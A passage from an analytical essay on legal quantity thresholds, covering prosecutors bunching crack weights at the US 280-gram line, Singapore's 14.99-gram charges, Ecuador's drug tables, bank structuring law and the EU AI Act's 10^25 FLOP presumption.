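The share rose by 3.4 points among black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.35 points among white defendants. The later period included only 544 white defendants, and the estimates imply that about nine of them were in the range, so the gap could have been due to chance. To check, Tuttle repeatedly placed white defendants in the range at random, at the rate observed for black and Hispanic defendants. Only six of 500 such trials produced a gap as large as the real one.

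### Why the evidence points to prosecutors

Dealers who knew about the new threshold would have wanted to stay below 280 grams, but the weights cluster at and just above it. Tuttle also followed the weights through the records of each stage.

| Records | Change after 2010 |
|---|---|
| Drug seizures | No bunching at 280 g |
| Florida state prison records | No change in the share of heavy cases |
| Federal prosecutors' case files | Share at 280–290 g up 7.8 points |
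| Federal sentencing records | Share at 280–290 g up 3.3 points |

The cluster first appears in the prosecutors' files. It should have appeared earlier, in the seizure records, if dealers had begun to carry ten ounces or police had begun to wait until they did. Florida's own share should have fallen if state authorities had sent their heaviest cases to federal court. Many of the prosecutors' files lack a weight. Even if all of those cases were outside the range, the increase would be 2.4 points, a large change from almost nothing.

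About 30% of the prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010 had an unusually large share of them at 280 to 290 grams. A single case could put a prosecutor in this group, so some may be there by chance, but two methods that allow for chance gave estimates between 22% and 30%. The same prosecutors also had more cases just above the new five-year line at 28 grams, and earlier had more at the old 50-gram line. Prosecutors who bunched cases in one district tended to do so again after moving to another, and their new colleagues then began to do it more as well.

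A change in the standard of proof provides another test. Until June 2013, a judge could decide the weight on the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that any fact triggering a minimum sentence must be proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Most defendants plead guilty, but the ruling let their lawyers threaten to contest a doubtful weight at trial. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016.

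Tuttle also estimates a sudden drop of about 15 points around the date of the ruling. This drop is larger than the average share itself, so it probably reflects a brief spike before the ruling as well as a lot of noise. With a window of only 60 days on either side, the drop is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The direction supports the theory that some of the weights would not have convinced a jury, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

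### Bargaining, extra evidence or bias

The number of cases above 290 grams rose slightly after 2010. It should have fallen if bunching came from plea bargains in which prosecutors and defendants negotiated larger amounts down to the threshold, as David Bjerk, another economist, had suggested. The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell enough to account for about 80% of the new cluster, although the margin of error runs from 48% to 114%. The increase in bunching was also larger among cases that went to trial, where no plea bargain had settled the weight.

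Tuttle's evidence that prosecutors raised weights is therefore good, but the higher weights weren't necessarily invented. Before 2010, a prosecutor who could prove 100 grams already had a ten-year minimum and little reason to look for more. After 2010, he had a reason to question another informant about another 180 grams, and the informant may have told the truth. Tuttle treats pre-2010 weights between 60 and 280 grams as a fair measure of what people trafficked, but they may often be too low.

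Harder searching for evidence by prosecutors explains the racial gap less well. Before 2010, the weights in that range were distributed almost identically for white defendants and for black and Hispanic defendants. If prosecutors later searched harder in every case, they should have found more evidence at similar rates for both groups, unless the black and Hispanic defendants had more unrecorded sales. Seizure records and a survey of prisoners showed no sign of this, and the gap remained among defendants with similar education or weapons involvement.

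The gap was largest in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur, which Tuttle takes as suggestive evidence of prejudice. The evidence is only suggestive because the searches measure attitudes across a state, not among its prosecutors. The prosecutors' files also don't record the defendant's race, so Tuttle could not directly compare how each prosecutor treated different groups.

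An earlier working paper for the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics concluded that this kind of discretion did not affect black and Hispanic defendants differently, but Tuttle notes that the paper did not separate the effect of thresholds from ordinary rounding. Cooper (2022), in a draft covering all types of drugs, also found that bunching at the minimums affected minorities more. Tuttle's *Replication package* (2026), available since March 2026, lets other researchers check the main study's calculations.

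After 2010, defendants with 270 to 280 grams received 9.6 years on average, and those just over the line, with 280 to 290 grams, received 11.4. Bjerk had found no such jump in data from 2011 and 2012. Tuttle also finds none in those two years, but finds a penalty of about two years over the longer period. The reform still shortened the average crack sentence by about 1.3 years, much more than the bunching added back.

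In August 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told prosecutors not to charge certain nonviolent defendants with little criminal history with drug quantities that triggered mandatory minimum sentences. A study summarised in the American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) found no evidence that this reduced racial disparity in sentences. Many eligible defendants were already getting sentences below the minimum through statutory exceptions.

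### Florida, where possession is trafficking

Under Florida law, anyone who knowingly possesses more than a set weight of a drug commits trafficking, even if everyone agrees that he meant to take it all himself. In New South Wales, he could try to defend himself by proving that the drugs were for his own use.

A man named Forrester, who had lost a lung to cancer and lived on disability insurance, used a forged prescription to get the painkiller oxycodone. According to the Orlando Advocate's *'Safety valve' wanted for mandatory-minimum drug law*, possession of the pills together with the forgery legally made him a trafficker. The judge sentenced Forrester to 15 years, telling him that he would have discussed drug rehabilitation if it had been an option.

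Florida also counted the weight of the whole pill. A tablet with 10 milligrams of hydrocodone, another painkiller, is mostly the ordinary pain reliever acetaminophen (paracetamol). By SaintPetersBlog's calculation, seven large tablets could reach the 4-gram threshold and trigger a three-year minimum sentence. Together they would contain 70 milligrams of hydrocodone, less than 2% of the weight counted.

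OPPAGA, the state legislature's research office, found that most people sent to prison for trafficking in prescription painkillers had substance abuse problems and little prior criminal involvement. According to SaintPetersBlog, OPPAGA's figures showed that 74% had never been to prison before, 81% had no earlier conviction for dealing and 65% had a substance abuse problem.

OPPAGA also found, however, that a majority of these people had sold pills to an informant or an undercover officer, so most were not users whom the law had mistaken for sellers. The law correctly treated them as suppliers, but it gave people selling a handful of tablets a penalty meant for serious traffickers. Stings also let officials influence the weight before an arrest. An undercover buyer who asks for seven tablets instead of six may add three years to the seller's sentence.

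Judges, prosecutors, defenders and police gave OPPAGA mixed opinions of the law, and some wanted to keep it as it was. In 2014, the legislature raised the thresholds. According to the Project on Accountable Justice, the 25-year minimum for hydrocodone now began at 462 pills instead of 44. Florida Trend later reported a three-year minimum for 7 to 14 grams of oxycodone. Florida changed the numbers but kept the rule, as New South Wales had done in 1988. *Why Florida Needs a Safety Valve*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that judges should be able to depart from the minimums because people still receive long sentences for pills that contain very little of the drug.

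Sevigny and Caulkins's 2004 study, in which more than a tenth of prisoners convicted of trafficking denied any part in it, provides national figures on such mismatches. It drew on interviews with almost 5,000 drug offenders and classed only 1.6% of those in federal prisons and 5.7% of those in state prisons as unambiguously low-level. The classification combined several signs of danger, culpability and harm, so a man who had never sold drugs could presumably be excluded from the low-level group because he had a gun or a large quantity of drugs. Kingpins were also rare, and most of these prisoners were somewhere in between, where weight is least informative about what a person did.

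### Two grams and fifteen grams

Singapore still uses both weights in *Ong Ah Chuan*, 2 grams of diamorphine (pure heroin) for the presumption of trafficking and 15 grams for the death penalty. Until 2013, the death penalty was mandatory in every case above 15 grams. Since then, judges have been able to impose life imprisonment on some couriers, mainly those the public prosecutor certifies as having helped the authorities against other traffickers. The penalty for 10 to 15 grams is a long prison term, according to Mothership's *S'porean drug trafficker, 58, avoids death penalty by 0.01g* (2025).

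A defendant can try to keep the weight counted against him below 15 grams by showing that he meant to use some of the heroin himself, because only the part for trafficking counts. This rarely helps someone with a large stock. The Singapore High Court (2004) found that a man with 226.57 grams had more than 15 grams for trafficking, which was enough for the death penalty, and altered the charge to reflect that finding.

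Singapore avoids the problem in *Chapman* by counting only the pure drug. Officers who arrested Mesnawi Dahri in 2023 found 713 grams of heroin mixture containing 14.99 grams of diamorphine for trafficking, according to Malay Mail (2025). In the United States or New South Wales, all 713 grams would have counted.

### Charged with 14.99 grams

Mesnawi's weight looks suspicious, because Singapore's prosecutors routinely use that exact figure when they don't want to seek the death penalty. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Ramalingam Ravinthran v Attorney-General* (2012) describes how they do it. In July 2006, a man named Sundar put a sports bag on the back seat of Ramalingam's car. It held a cannabis mixture and, separately, 5,560.1 grams of cannabis, more than eleven times the 500-gram threshold for the death penalty.

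Prosecutors charged Sundar with trafficking in "not less than 499.99 grams" of cannabis, and a similarly reduced amount of the mixture. He pleaded guilty and received 20 years in prison and 24 strokes of the cane. The prosecutors charged Ramalingam with trafficking in the full weight of the same drugs and called Sundar as a witness against him, and Ramalingam was sentenced to death.

Ramalingam's lawyer argued that charging two weights for one bag defied the laws of nature. The judges conceded that the wording was "somewhat artificial" but found it lawful. They said that prosecutors were choosing a less serious charge without denying the laboratory result, and that they could consider each man's blame, the evidence against him and his willingness to testify. To succeed, Ramalingam needed evidence that the prosecutors were biased or had considered something irrelevant. The difference between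 the charges was not such evidence, even if the two men were equally guilty.

Three months later, the same court rejected a similar challenge in *Quek Hock Lye v Public Prosecutor* (2012). Officers had found 62.14 grams of diamorphine in a flat. One conspirator, Winai, pleaded guilty to possessing "not less than 14.99" grams and testified for the prosecution, while Quek received the death sentence for the full amount. The practice has continued, and a judgment of the Singapore High Court (2019) mentions another offender who pleaded guilty to a charge with the same wording.

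Mesnawi's case could be another example. Prosecutors first charged him with at least 15 grams and later with "not less than 14.99", as Sun (2025) reports in *Drug trafficker, 58, avoids death penalty by 0.01g*. But Malay Mail says they changed the charge after verifying the weight, so the laboratory may have found 14.99 grams. An outsider can't tell, because prosecutors use the same wording for a measured weight as for one reduced to spare the defendant the death penalty.

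### Why a steep penalty moves the number

Tuttle assumes that prosecutors value crossing the threshold but find it costly to prove additional drugs. A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose a prosecutor can already prove w grams, the threshold is T grams, reaching it is worth G to him and each further gram costs c to prove. Pushing the case up to the threshold is worthwhile if

G > c × (T − w)

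If crossing the 280-gram line is worth 100 hours of a prosecutor's work and each additional gram takes half an hour to prove, he will try to raise any case above 80 grams to 280. If a stricter standard of proof doubles the work, he will do so only for cases above 180 grams. A larger jump in penalty at the line makes crossing it worth more hours, so he will try to raise lighter cases too. A smaller jump would lead him to raise fewer cases, which is an argument for penalties that rise gradually.

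Charging a lower weight is much easier than charging a higher one. A prosecutor who can prove 62 grams can also prove 14.99 without further evidence. In Singapore, charging the lower weight can spare a defendant the death penalty, which gives prosecutors a humane reason to do it and a powerful way to persuade an accomplice to testify.

Fixed weights are supposed to ensure that like cases are treated alike by removing judgement. In both countries, officials still exercise judgement when they write the charge, and the public sees less of it there than in a judge's reasons for a sentence. After the Ramalingam ruling, the opposition politician Pritam Singh (2012), in *COS 2012 Debates*, asked in parliament whether the Attorney-General should have to explain such decisions. Secrecy protects informants, but it also makes it very hard for defendants to find the evidence of bias that the court requires.

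### Does the capital line deter trafficking?

Singapore's government defends the 15-gram line, and similar lines for other drugs, mainly by arguing that they deter traffickers. In his *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question*, home affairs minister K. Shanmugam gave two findings about the capital thresholds introduced in 1990. In the four years after the death penalty began to apply above 1,200 grams of opium, the average weight trafficked fell by 66%. For cannabis, where the line was 500 grams, the probability that a trafficker would exceed it fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. He called the conclusions from such research tentative. In May 2024 he was more confident, and told parliament that the evidence "shows clearly" that the death penalty deters (The Diplomat, 2024).

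The figures are good evidence that traffickers pay attention to thresholds. The Ministry of Home Affairs adds in its *Response to IDPC* (2022) that convicted traffickers who knew about the severe penalties deliberately trafficked in smaller amounts. But a smaller average load doesn't mean fewer drugs, because a man who makes two trips with 400 grams of cannabis instead of one with 800 stays below the threshold and delivers just as much. The figures would be even weaker evidence if they came from charges instead of laboratory reports, because prosecutors also lower the average when they write 499.99 grams on a charge sheet.

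In 2024 the ministry also surveyed 12,000 people in six cities in the region, and most believed that Singapore's laws deterred serious crimes such as drug trafficking (*Large Majority of People in the Region Agree*, 2025). This shows that the policy is well known, but it is weak evidence about behaviour, since few respondents were ever likely to smuggle heroin.

In *Singapore's death penalty for drug trafficking* (2023), Mai Sato of Monash University reviewed the ministry's studies and found that they support the policy much less strongly than officials claim. The Diplomat goes further and calls the deterrence argument neither provable nor disprovable, but researchers could test it by comparing a drug's total supply or street price before and after a penalty changed. The 1990 figures instead measure the size of each load, which a trafficker can reduce without selling less.

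## Dividing quantities to stay below the line: drug tables and bank reporting

Judging by Singapore's figures, traffickers seem to carry less when a heavier load could mean execution. It is less certain that ordinary dealers divide their stock to stay below a limit. Danish legislators acted in 1997 on the belief that dealers do this, and British police chiefs later predicted that they would. A similar belief contributed to Ecuador's drastic cut in its thresholds in 2015. Bankers and prosecutors call this kind of splitting "structuring", and in American banking it is a crime in itself.

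### Ecuador's two sets of limits

Ecuador's 2008 constitution prohibited the criminalisation of drug use, according to the Observatorio Ecuatoriano de Crimen Organizado (2025). Police still had to tell users from dealers, so in 2013 the national drug council, CONSEP, published a table of the maximum amounts a person could hold for personal use. The limits included 10 grams of marijuana, 1 gram of cocaine and 0.1 grams of heroin, according to Medios Rioja, an Argentine news site.

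A new criminal code added a second set of limits in 2014, for traffickers. The old law had punished every drug offence with 12 to 25 years in prison. According to WOLA (2017), a research and advocacy group in Washington, the new code divided trafficking into four scales by weight, with sentences of two to six months for the lowest, one to three years for the medium, five to seven years for the high and 10 to 13 years for the largest.

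A street dealer therefore had two limits to stay below. He might go free if he carried less than the personal-use limit, and he faced six months at most if the amount fell within the lowest scale. President Rafael Correa later complained that these sentences were so short that judges could not even hold a dealer before trial.

The newspaper El Comercio reported that police in Quito broke up an alleged gang, arresting 22 people and seizing more than 406 kilograms of drugs. Police said the gang sent saleswomen into the streets with small doses, never more than the limits for personal use or the lowest scale, and that the women went back once they had sold them. The interior ministry then asked CONSEP to lower the limits.

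This is the tactic that critics of thresholds predict, but it is one case, described by police whose ministry wanted lower limits. Street sellers also have other reasons to carry very little, since a seller with ten doses loses less to a robber or a police search than one with a hundred. In 2014 the upper limit of the lowest scale was 50 grams of cocaine or 300 grams of marijuana, so a woman selling single doses would stay below it without trying.

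Better evidence would come from comparing the weights of drugs that police seized from street sellers before and after each change in the law. If dealers were adjusting to the table, the amounts they carried should have clustered just below the 2014 limits and then fallen when the limits did. Researchers used similar records to find the bunching by American prosecutors, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Ecuador.

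*Drogas, castigo y poder pastoral en Ecuador* (Pontón Cevallos and Jarrín Balarezo, 2023) reports that judges ordered pre-trial detention for 79% of people caught in the act of a drug offence in July 2014, but only 21% in April 2015. This drop explains why police disliked the new limits and shows that a dealer had a lot to gain by staying below them. But the share would have fallen even if every dealer had carried the same amount as before, because the law now treated that amount more leniently.

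They also report that small-scale dealing made up 16% of drug seizures between 2014 and 2021 but 88% of drug arrests. Splitting could produce this pattern, but so could police mostly arresting people on street corners, in a market where small sellers have always carried small amounts. The evidence that Ecuador's dealers split their stock because of the table is therefore weak, though the tactic is easy and obvious enough that some of them probably did.

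### Smaller amounts, and then no table

In September 2015, the government reduced the trafficking amounts. It first justified the cuts by citing heroin use among young people in certain cities, which Pontón Cevallos and Jarrín Balarezo describe as growing but marginal. Days later it extended the cuts to other drugs because police said the tables were encouraging sales to schoolchildren.

| Drug | Top of lowest scale, 2014 | Top of lowest scale, 2015 | Top of medium scale, 2014 | Top of medium scale, 2015 |
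|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 1 g | 0.1 g | 5 g | 0.2 g |
| Cocaine base paste | 50 g | 2 g | 500 g | 50 g |
| Cocaine powder | 50 g | 1 g | 2,000 g | 50 g |
| Marijuana | 300 g | 20 g | 2,000 g | 300 g |

A separate law raised the sentences to between one and three years for the lowest scale and between three and five for the medium one. Under the 2014 rules, trafficking 0.3 grams of heroin had carried two to six months in prison. After the changes, the same amount fell in the high scale, which carried five to seven years.

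Lower limits make splitting harder. A gang that wants to sell Q grams without anyone carrying more than T grams at a time needs at least Q/T trips, and each trip risks arrest. For a kilogram of cocaine, that is 20 trips with a limit of 50 grams and 1,000 trips with a limit of 1 gram.

Lower limits also affect people who are not splitting quantities. Someone who bought 1.5 grams of cocaine for himself was over the personal-use limit, and if the court took him for a dealer, he was now in the medium scale. Pontón Cevallos and Jarrín Balarezo report that the number of people in prison for drug offences more than doubled in the two years after the reform. Longer sentences and more pre-trial detention contributed to the increase, as did the lower limits, and the figures don't show how many prisoners were users.

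The top of the lowest scale had fallen by at least 90% for all four drugs, but the next governments still blamed the remaining table for small-scale dealing. Primicias' *Tabla de consumo de drogas tiene los días contados, anuncia el Gobierno* reports that Alexandra Vela, a minister under President Guillermo Lasso, announced a plan to abolish the personal-use limits. Lasso's successor, Daniel Noboa, ordered their repeal on 24 November 2023, the day after he took office. He said the table encouraged small-scale dealing, according to Primicias' *Presidente Noboa dispone la eliminación de la tabla de consumo de drogas* (2023), but he does not seem to have offered data on how dealers used it.

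Without the table, judges had no fixed way to separate use from trafficking. The following month, the National Court ruled that possession alone could not prove the offence, Primicias reported in *Corte Nacional de Justicia soluciona vacío legal sobre tabla de drogas*. The court's resolution replaced the quantities with criteria about intent, according to Tomalá Andrade and Romero Castro's *Legal scope of the repeal of the drug consumption table*.

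The repeal removed dealers' incentive to split their drugs to stay below the personal-use limit, but it also took that limit away from users. A law article, *Vulneración de derechos constitucionales tras la eliminación de la tabla de consumo*, argues that the repeal damaged legal certainty and equality before the law, especially for young and poor people. The table had not protected users reliably either. TNI's *About drug law reform in Ecuador* says that judges had found the thresholds hard to apply and preferred simply to punish possession. Abraham Aguirre, a human rights lawyer quoted by Morales (2025) in *Tabla de drogas eliminada*, says that many users went to prison while the table was in force.

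In June 2025, Ecuador's parliament told the health ministry, the prosecution service and the council that runs the courts to write new criteria together. Morales reports that these would no longer depend on weight. However, the broadcaster Ecuavisa ran a headline comparing "Noboa's" table with the old one, so fixed amounts may have returned.

Mexico's 2009 law also had two lines, but they were much further apart. The personal-use limits included 5 grams of cannabis and half a gram of cocaine. State courts handled dealing in amounts below 1,000 times those limits, and anything larger was a federal crime with heavier penalties. Staying below the lower line was impractical for most dealers, because many customers bought more than half a gram of cocaine at once. The upper line was easier to stay below, since a dealer with a kilogram of cocaine could split it into three loads of about 333 grams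 and keep each of them out of federal court. Data on whether Mexican dealers did this are even scarcer than for Ecuador.

### Counting sales instead of grams

In New South Wales, sellers cannot avoid the offence of "ongoing supply" by splitting their drugs into smaller amounts. Gregoire and Nedim explain that it applies to anyone who supplies any quantity of a drug for financial or material reward on at least three occasions within 30 days, and that the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A seller who repeatedly went out with a few doses, as the Quito police described, could commit this offence in an afternoon.

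The rule's advantage is that it punishes selling itself, so nobody has to infer dealing from weight. A user who buys in bulk and sells nothing does not break it. But the police must prove three sales, which takes surveillance, an undercover buyer or a customer willing to testify, and deemed supply was meant to spare them that work.

The offence also treats frequency as a sign of seriousness, but frequency can be as misleading as weight. An addict who sells one pill on each of three evenings to pay for his own drugs faces a maximum of 20 years, while a man who sells 200 grams of cocaine in one transaction faces a maximum of 15, because a commercial quantity starts at 250 grams. Judges can sentence the addict far below the maximum, but he is still charged with the more serious offence.

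### Adding the small amounts together

Prosecutors in Tasmania instead tried to keep the threshold and add up the amounts. In *Tasmania v Spence*, the accused had imported small quantities of methamphetamine by post over several weeks. There was no evidence that she ever had a trafficable quantity at one time or in one package, but the total was above the threshold. The prosecution argued that the total was enough for deemed supply, and that she therefore had to prove she was not a dealer.

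The Tasmanian Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors count every gram that a user imported or transported over a period of time. If they could, the judge said, "drug users who were not involved in trafficking at all would be caught" (quoted by Hughes and colleagues).

The arithmetic supports the court. A person who uses r grams a day will have held a total of T grams after T/r days. At a quarter of a gram a day, roughly a typical session in the Australian surveys, a heroin user would reach the 3-gram threshold in New South Wales after 12 days. If amounts were added up with no time limit, the law would eventually presume every regular user to be a trafficker, starting with the heaviest users, who are often the most dependent.

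The ruling leaves a gap, since a dealer who receives a small packet every few days can also avoid the presumption. Prosecutors can still charge him with trafficking and prove it with evidence from his messages, money or customers, as they must in Queensland for any quantity.

Australia's federal law does allow prosecutors to add amounts together, but it limits the time. Sales of small parcels count towards one total if each is within seven days of another, and importations if they are within 30 days of each other, according to the Hobart Community Legal Service. The prosecution has to give notice that it will rely on this and describe the conduct in detail. It can also combine different drugs, so half a commercial quantity of heroin and half a commercial quantity of cocaine make one commercial quantity. In general, the accused is over the line if

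heroin sold / heroin threshold + cocaine sold / cocaine threshold ≥ 1

This stops a dealer from avoiding a heavier charge by dealing in several different drugs. For sales, the rule also avoids the problem in *Spence*, because people who only buy and use drugs have no sales to add up. But the time limit is a new threshold, which a dealer can avoid by leaving eight days between parcels. And if the law only requires each parcel to be within seven days of another, it can link a long chain of them, so a man who sold one gram every Friday for a year could be charged with selling 52 grams.

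American federal prosecutors can add up amounts across people as well as over time by charging a conspiracy. Conspiring to sell drugs carries the same penalties as selling them. Suppose ten people each sell 1 gram of crack a day for the same supplier. After 28 days the group has sold 280 grams, which is enough for the ten-year minimum, even though no seller ever carried more than a gram.

The total quantity sold in such a scheme is a much better measure of the organiser's blame than the amount police could find on one seller. It is a bad measure of a lookout's blame, which doesn't grow with every gram that someone else sells. The federal sentencing guidelines count other people's drugs against him only if they were part of the activity he agreed to join and he could reasonably have foreseen them. That limit helps someone who turned up for one weekend, but does little for a lookout who stood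 there all month and saw every sale.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

Splitting is much easier to see in banking than in drug dealing, because banks record every deposit, while no one records the trips a dealer makes without being caught. American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government, and must add together transactions from the same day. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that the reports help it investigate crimes and terrorism.

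A customer with $19,800 could avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Monday and the rest on Tuesday. Congress could have made banks add up deposits over a week, but then a restaurant that took in $3,000 of cash a day would have triggered a report every week. Instead, in 1986, Congress made structuring, or dividing money to prevent a report, a crime. Two deposits of $9,900 are still legal if the customer happened to have that much cash to deposit each day.

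The rule depends on the customer's state of mind, and in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court had to decide how much a customer must know to be convicted. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler, owed a Reno casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment that large, but not a cashier's check. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

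Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. But the law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people may have innocent reasons to avoid a report, such as fear of burglary or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The dissenters relied on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and doubted that anyone would go from bank to bank like this without suspecting it was wrong.

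Congress sided with the dissenters and removed the word "willfully" later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant structured the transactions, knew that banks had to report large sums, and intended to prevent a report. They do not have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime or that the money came from criminal activity.

### Whose money the government took

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, shows the effects of that choice. The auditors took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money through civil proceedings, mainly for structuring. In 252 of the 278 cases where they could determine the source of the money (91%), they found no evidence that it came from a crime or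 was involved in any other illegal activity.

The auditors could not tell whether the money was criminal in another 23 cases. Even if it was in all 23, the share of cases without evidence of criminal money would still be 84%. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the remaining 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents usually identified them from the pattern of their deposits and seized the money before asking for an explanation. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

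The 91% figure shows that agents were mostly using the structuring law against people they could not connect to the crimes that the reports are supposed to uncover. It does not mean that most people who structure deposits are honest. TIGTA found no evidence of other crimes, which is weaker than finding that there were none, and it thought that some of the deposit patterns might point to tax avoidance. The sample also left out cases in which agents had seized money mainly for another crime, such as money laundering, and those cases would have included many of the drug dealers.

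According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the IRS replied that it had never broken the law, because the statute does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. That is correct, and the lack of a distinction is the statute's weakness. The agents may well have been right that many of these shopkeepers split their deposits to avoid a report, but the mistake was to treat this as a good sign of a serious crime.

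Every aggregation rule involves some version of this trade-off, including any rule for AI training runs divided into parts. A rule that adds amounts up automatically, as the Tasmanian prosecutors wanted, stops dealers from avoiding the threshold by dividing quantities, but it also catches people whose ordinary behaviour adds up to a large total. A rule that requires proof of intent should spare those people, but thresholds were meant to make such proof unnecessary, and officials are then tempted to infer intent from the pattern of amounts.

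In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019, so IRS agents now need evidence that structured money came from an illegal source, or that its owner was hiding another crime, before they can seize it.

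## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is a rebuttable presumption, like Australia's deemed supply laws. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes it is among the most capable models in existence. The model's developer has to disprove this to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises such companies through its AI Office.

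### From compute to systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model falls into the "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Deciding what counts towards that total is difficult.

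Only the step from compute to capabilities is a presumption. The step from capabilities to systemic risk follows ipso jure.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so a model can stop meeting it without changing, because other models have improved. The 10^25 figure does not rise as models improve, and much of the argument about the threshold comes from this mismatch.

The Commission originally planned a second, lower presumption for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its draft guidelines of April 2025 set that threshold at 10^22 operations and made it rebuttable, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The final text in July raised the threshold to 10^23 and made it only indicative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that several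 of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from universities and research non-profits, and that the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The Commission could raise this threshold tenfold in three months because the guidelines are not binding law, whereas the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself.

### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 gives a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, two weeks to notify the European Commission. The two weeks start when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 112*, justifies the early start on the grounds that a company has to reserve its chips well in advance and so can know the total computation before training ends. The Commission expects providers to estimate this total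 before a large training run begins.

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, thought that a developer would usually be sure that a model would cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run. Suppose a company commits its chips on 1 March to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that starts on 20 March. Its notification is due by 15 March, five days before training starts.

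Such early notice lets the regulator prepare, but Erben and colleagues concede that it may not help much in judging risk. They suggest that companies instead notify the regulator three times, first when they allocate the compute, then in more detail after training, and again when the model is final. The first notice would include the number and type of chips, how long they will run and how heavily the company expects to use them, so that officials could check the arithmetic.

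### Arguing against classification

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, according to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 52 AI Act*. These must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden, because the classification stands if the arguments fail to convince the Commission. The Act does not say how probable the provider's account must be, but a duty to demonstrate is closer to the legal burden in New South Wales than to the evidential burden in the abandoned British rule, under which raising a doubt would have been enough.

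The arguments are due with the notification, which may be due before training, when there is no model to test. The European Commission addresses this problem by accepting new information later. It can also allow for uncertainty in its decision and set conditions for reconsidering the case.

A provider's most direct argument is that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Pointing to safeguards generally doesn't help its case. If a provider has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons, the refusals may reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but in the Commission's view the model still presents that risk and the provider must still manage it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end from that day and not retroactively.

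Because the standard is relative, the presumption should get easier to rebut every year. A company that trained an ordinary model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 was close to the frontier, but one that does so in late 2026 is probably far behind it and can show this with published test results. If efficient training methods let its model match the leading ones, the presumption is correct for that model.

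No provider appears to have rebutted the presumption, at least publicly. The European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions explain the procedure but mention no case. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies submit notifications through a confidential platform, so officials may have received or even accepted arguments without announcing it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, which would show which models had left the category, but the Commission does not seem to have published one yet.

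Companies have commercial reasons not to try to rebut the presumption. A company that rebuts it must state in writing that its product is not among the best, and most of the companies concerned also make larger models that would remain in the category anyway.

The stakes are very different from those in drug cases. David Oakes faced life imprisonment if he could not prove that his hashish oil was for his own use. A provider that cannot rebut the AI Act's presumption has to test its model, report accidents and guard against theft, but it has not committed an offence. The provider can also produce evidence much more easily, by running a benchmark on its own model, whereas a heroin user may have only his own testimony.

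### Designating a model below the line

A model below 10^25 operations can still enter the category if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute and test results. The Commission also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Autonomy counts too, which matters for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

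The annex also presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Reach is only one of the criteria, so meeting this number does not automatically classify the model. But it lets the Commission consider a very widely used model whose training compute was below the compute threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model that belongs in the category but that its provider failed to report, as DATUREX's *Recital 113* explains. The provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, but must wait at least six months after the decision.

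| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Not above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | In the category | Outside it |
| Who has to make the case for a change | Provider | Commission |
| When the extra duties begin in practice | On crossing the line | On designation |

The last row of the table describes a rule that is more lenient to providers than the Act's wording. On a strict reading of the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk from the start, however little compute went into it. But the Commission has told providers below the threshold that it does not expect them to notify it or carry out the safety duties unless it designates their model. In practice, a developer with a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations can wait for the Commission to designate it before doing either.

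The Commission's official answers list no model that it has designated this way, so the power has not yet visibly corrected the threshold's under-inclusion. There may have been no model that needed designation, or designation may take more effort than the AI Office can spare.

### The duties and the fines

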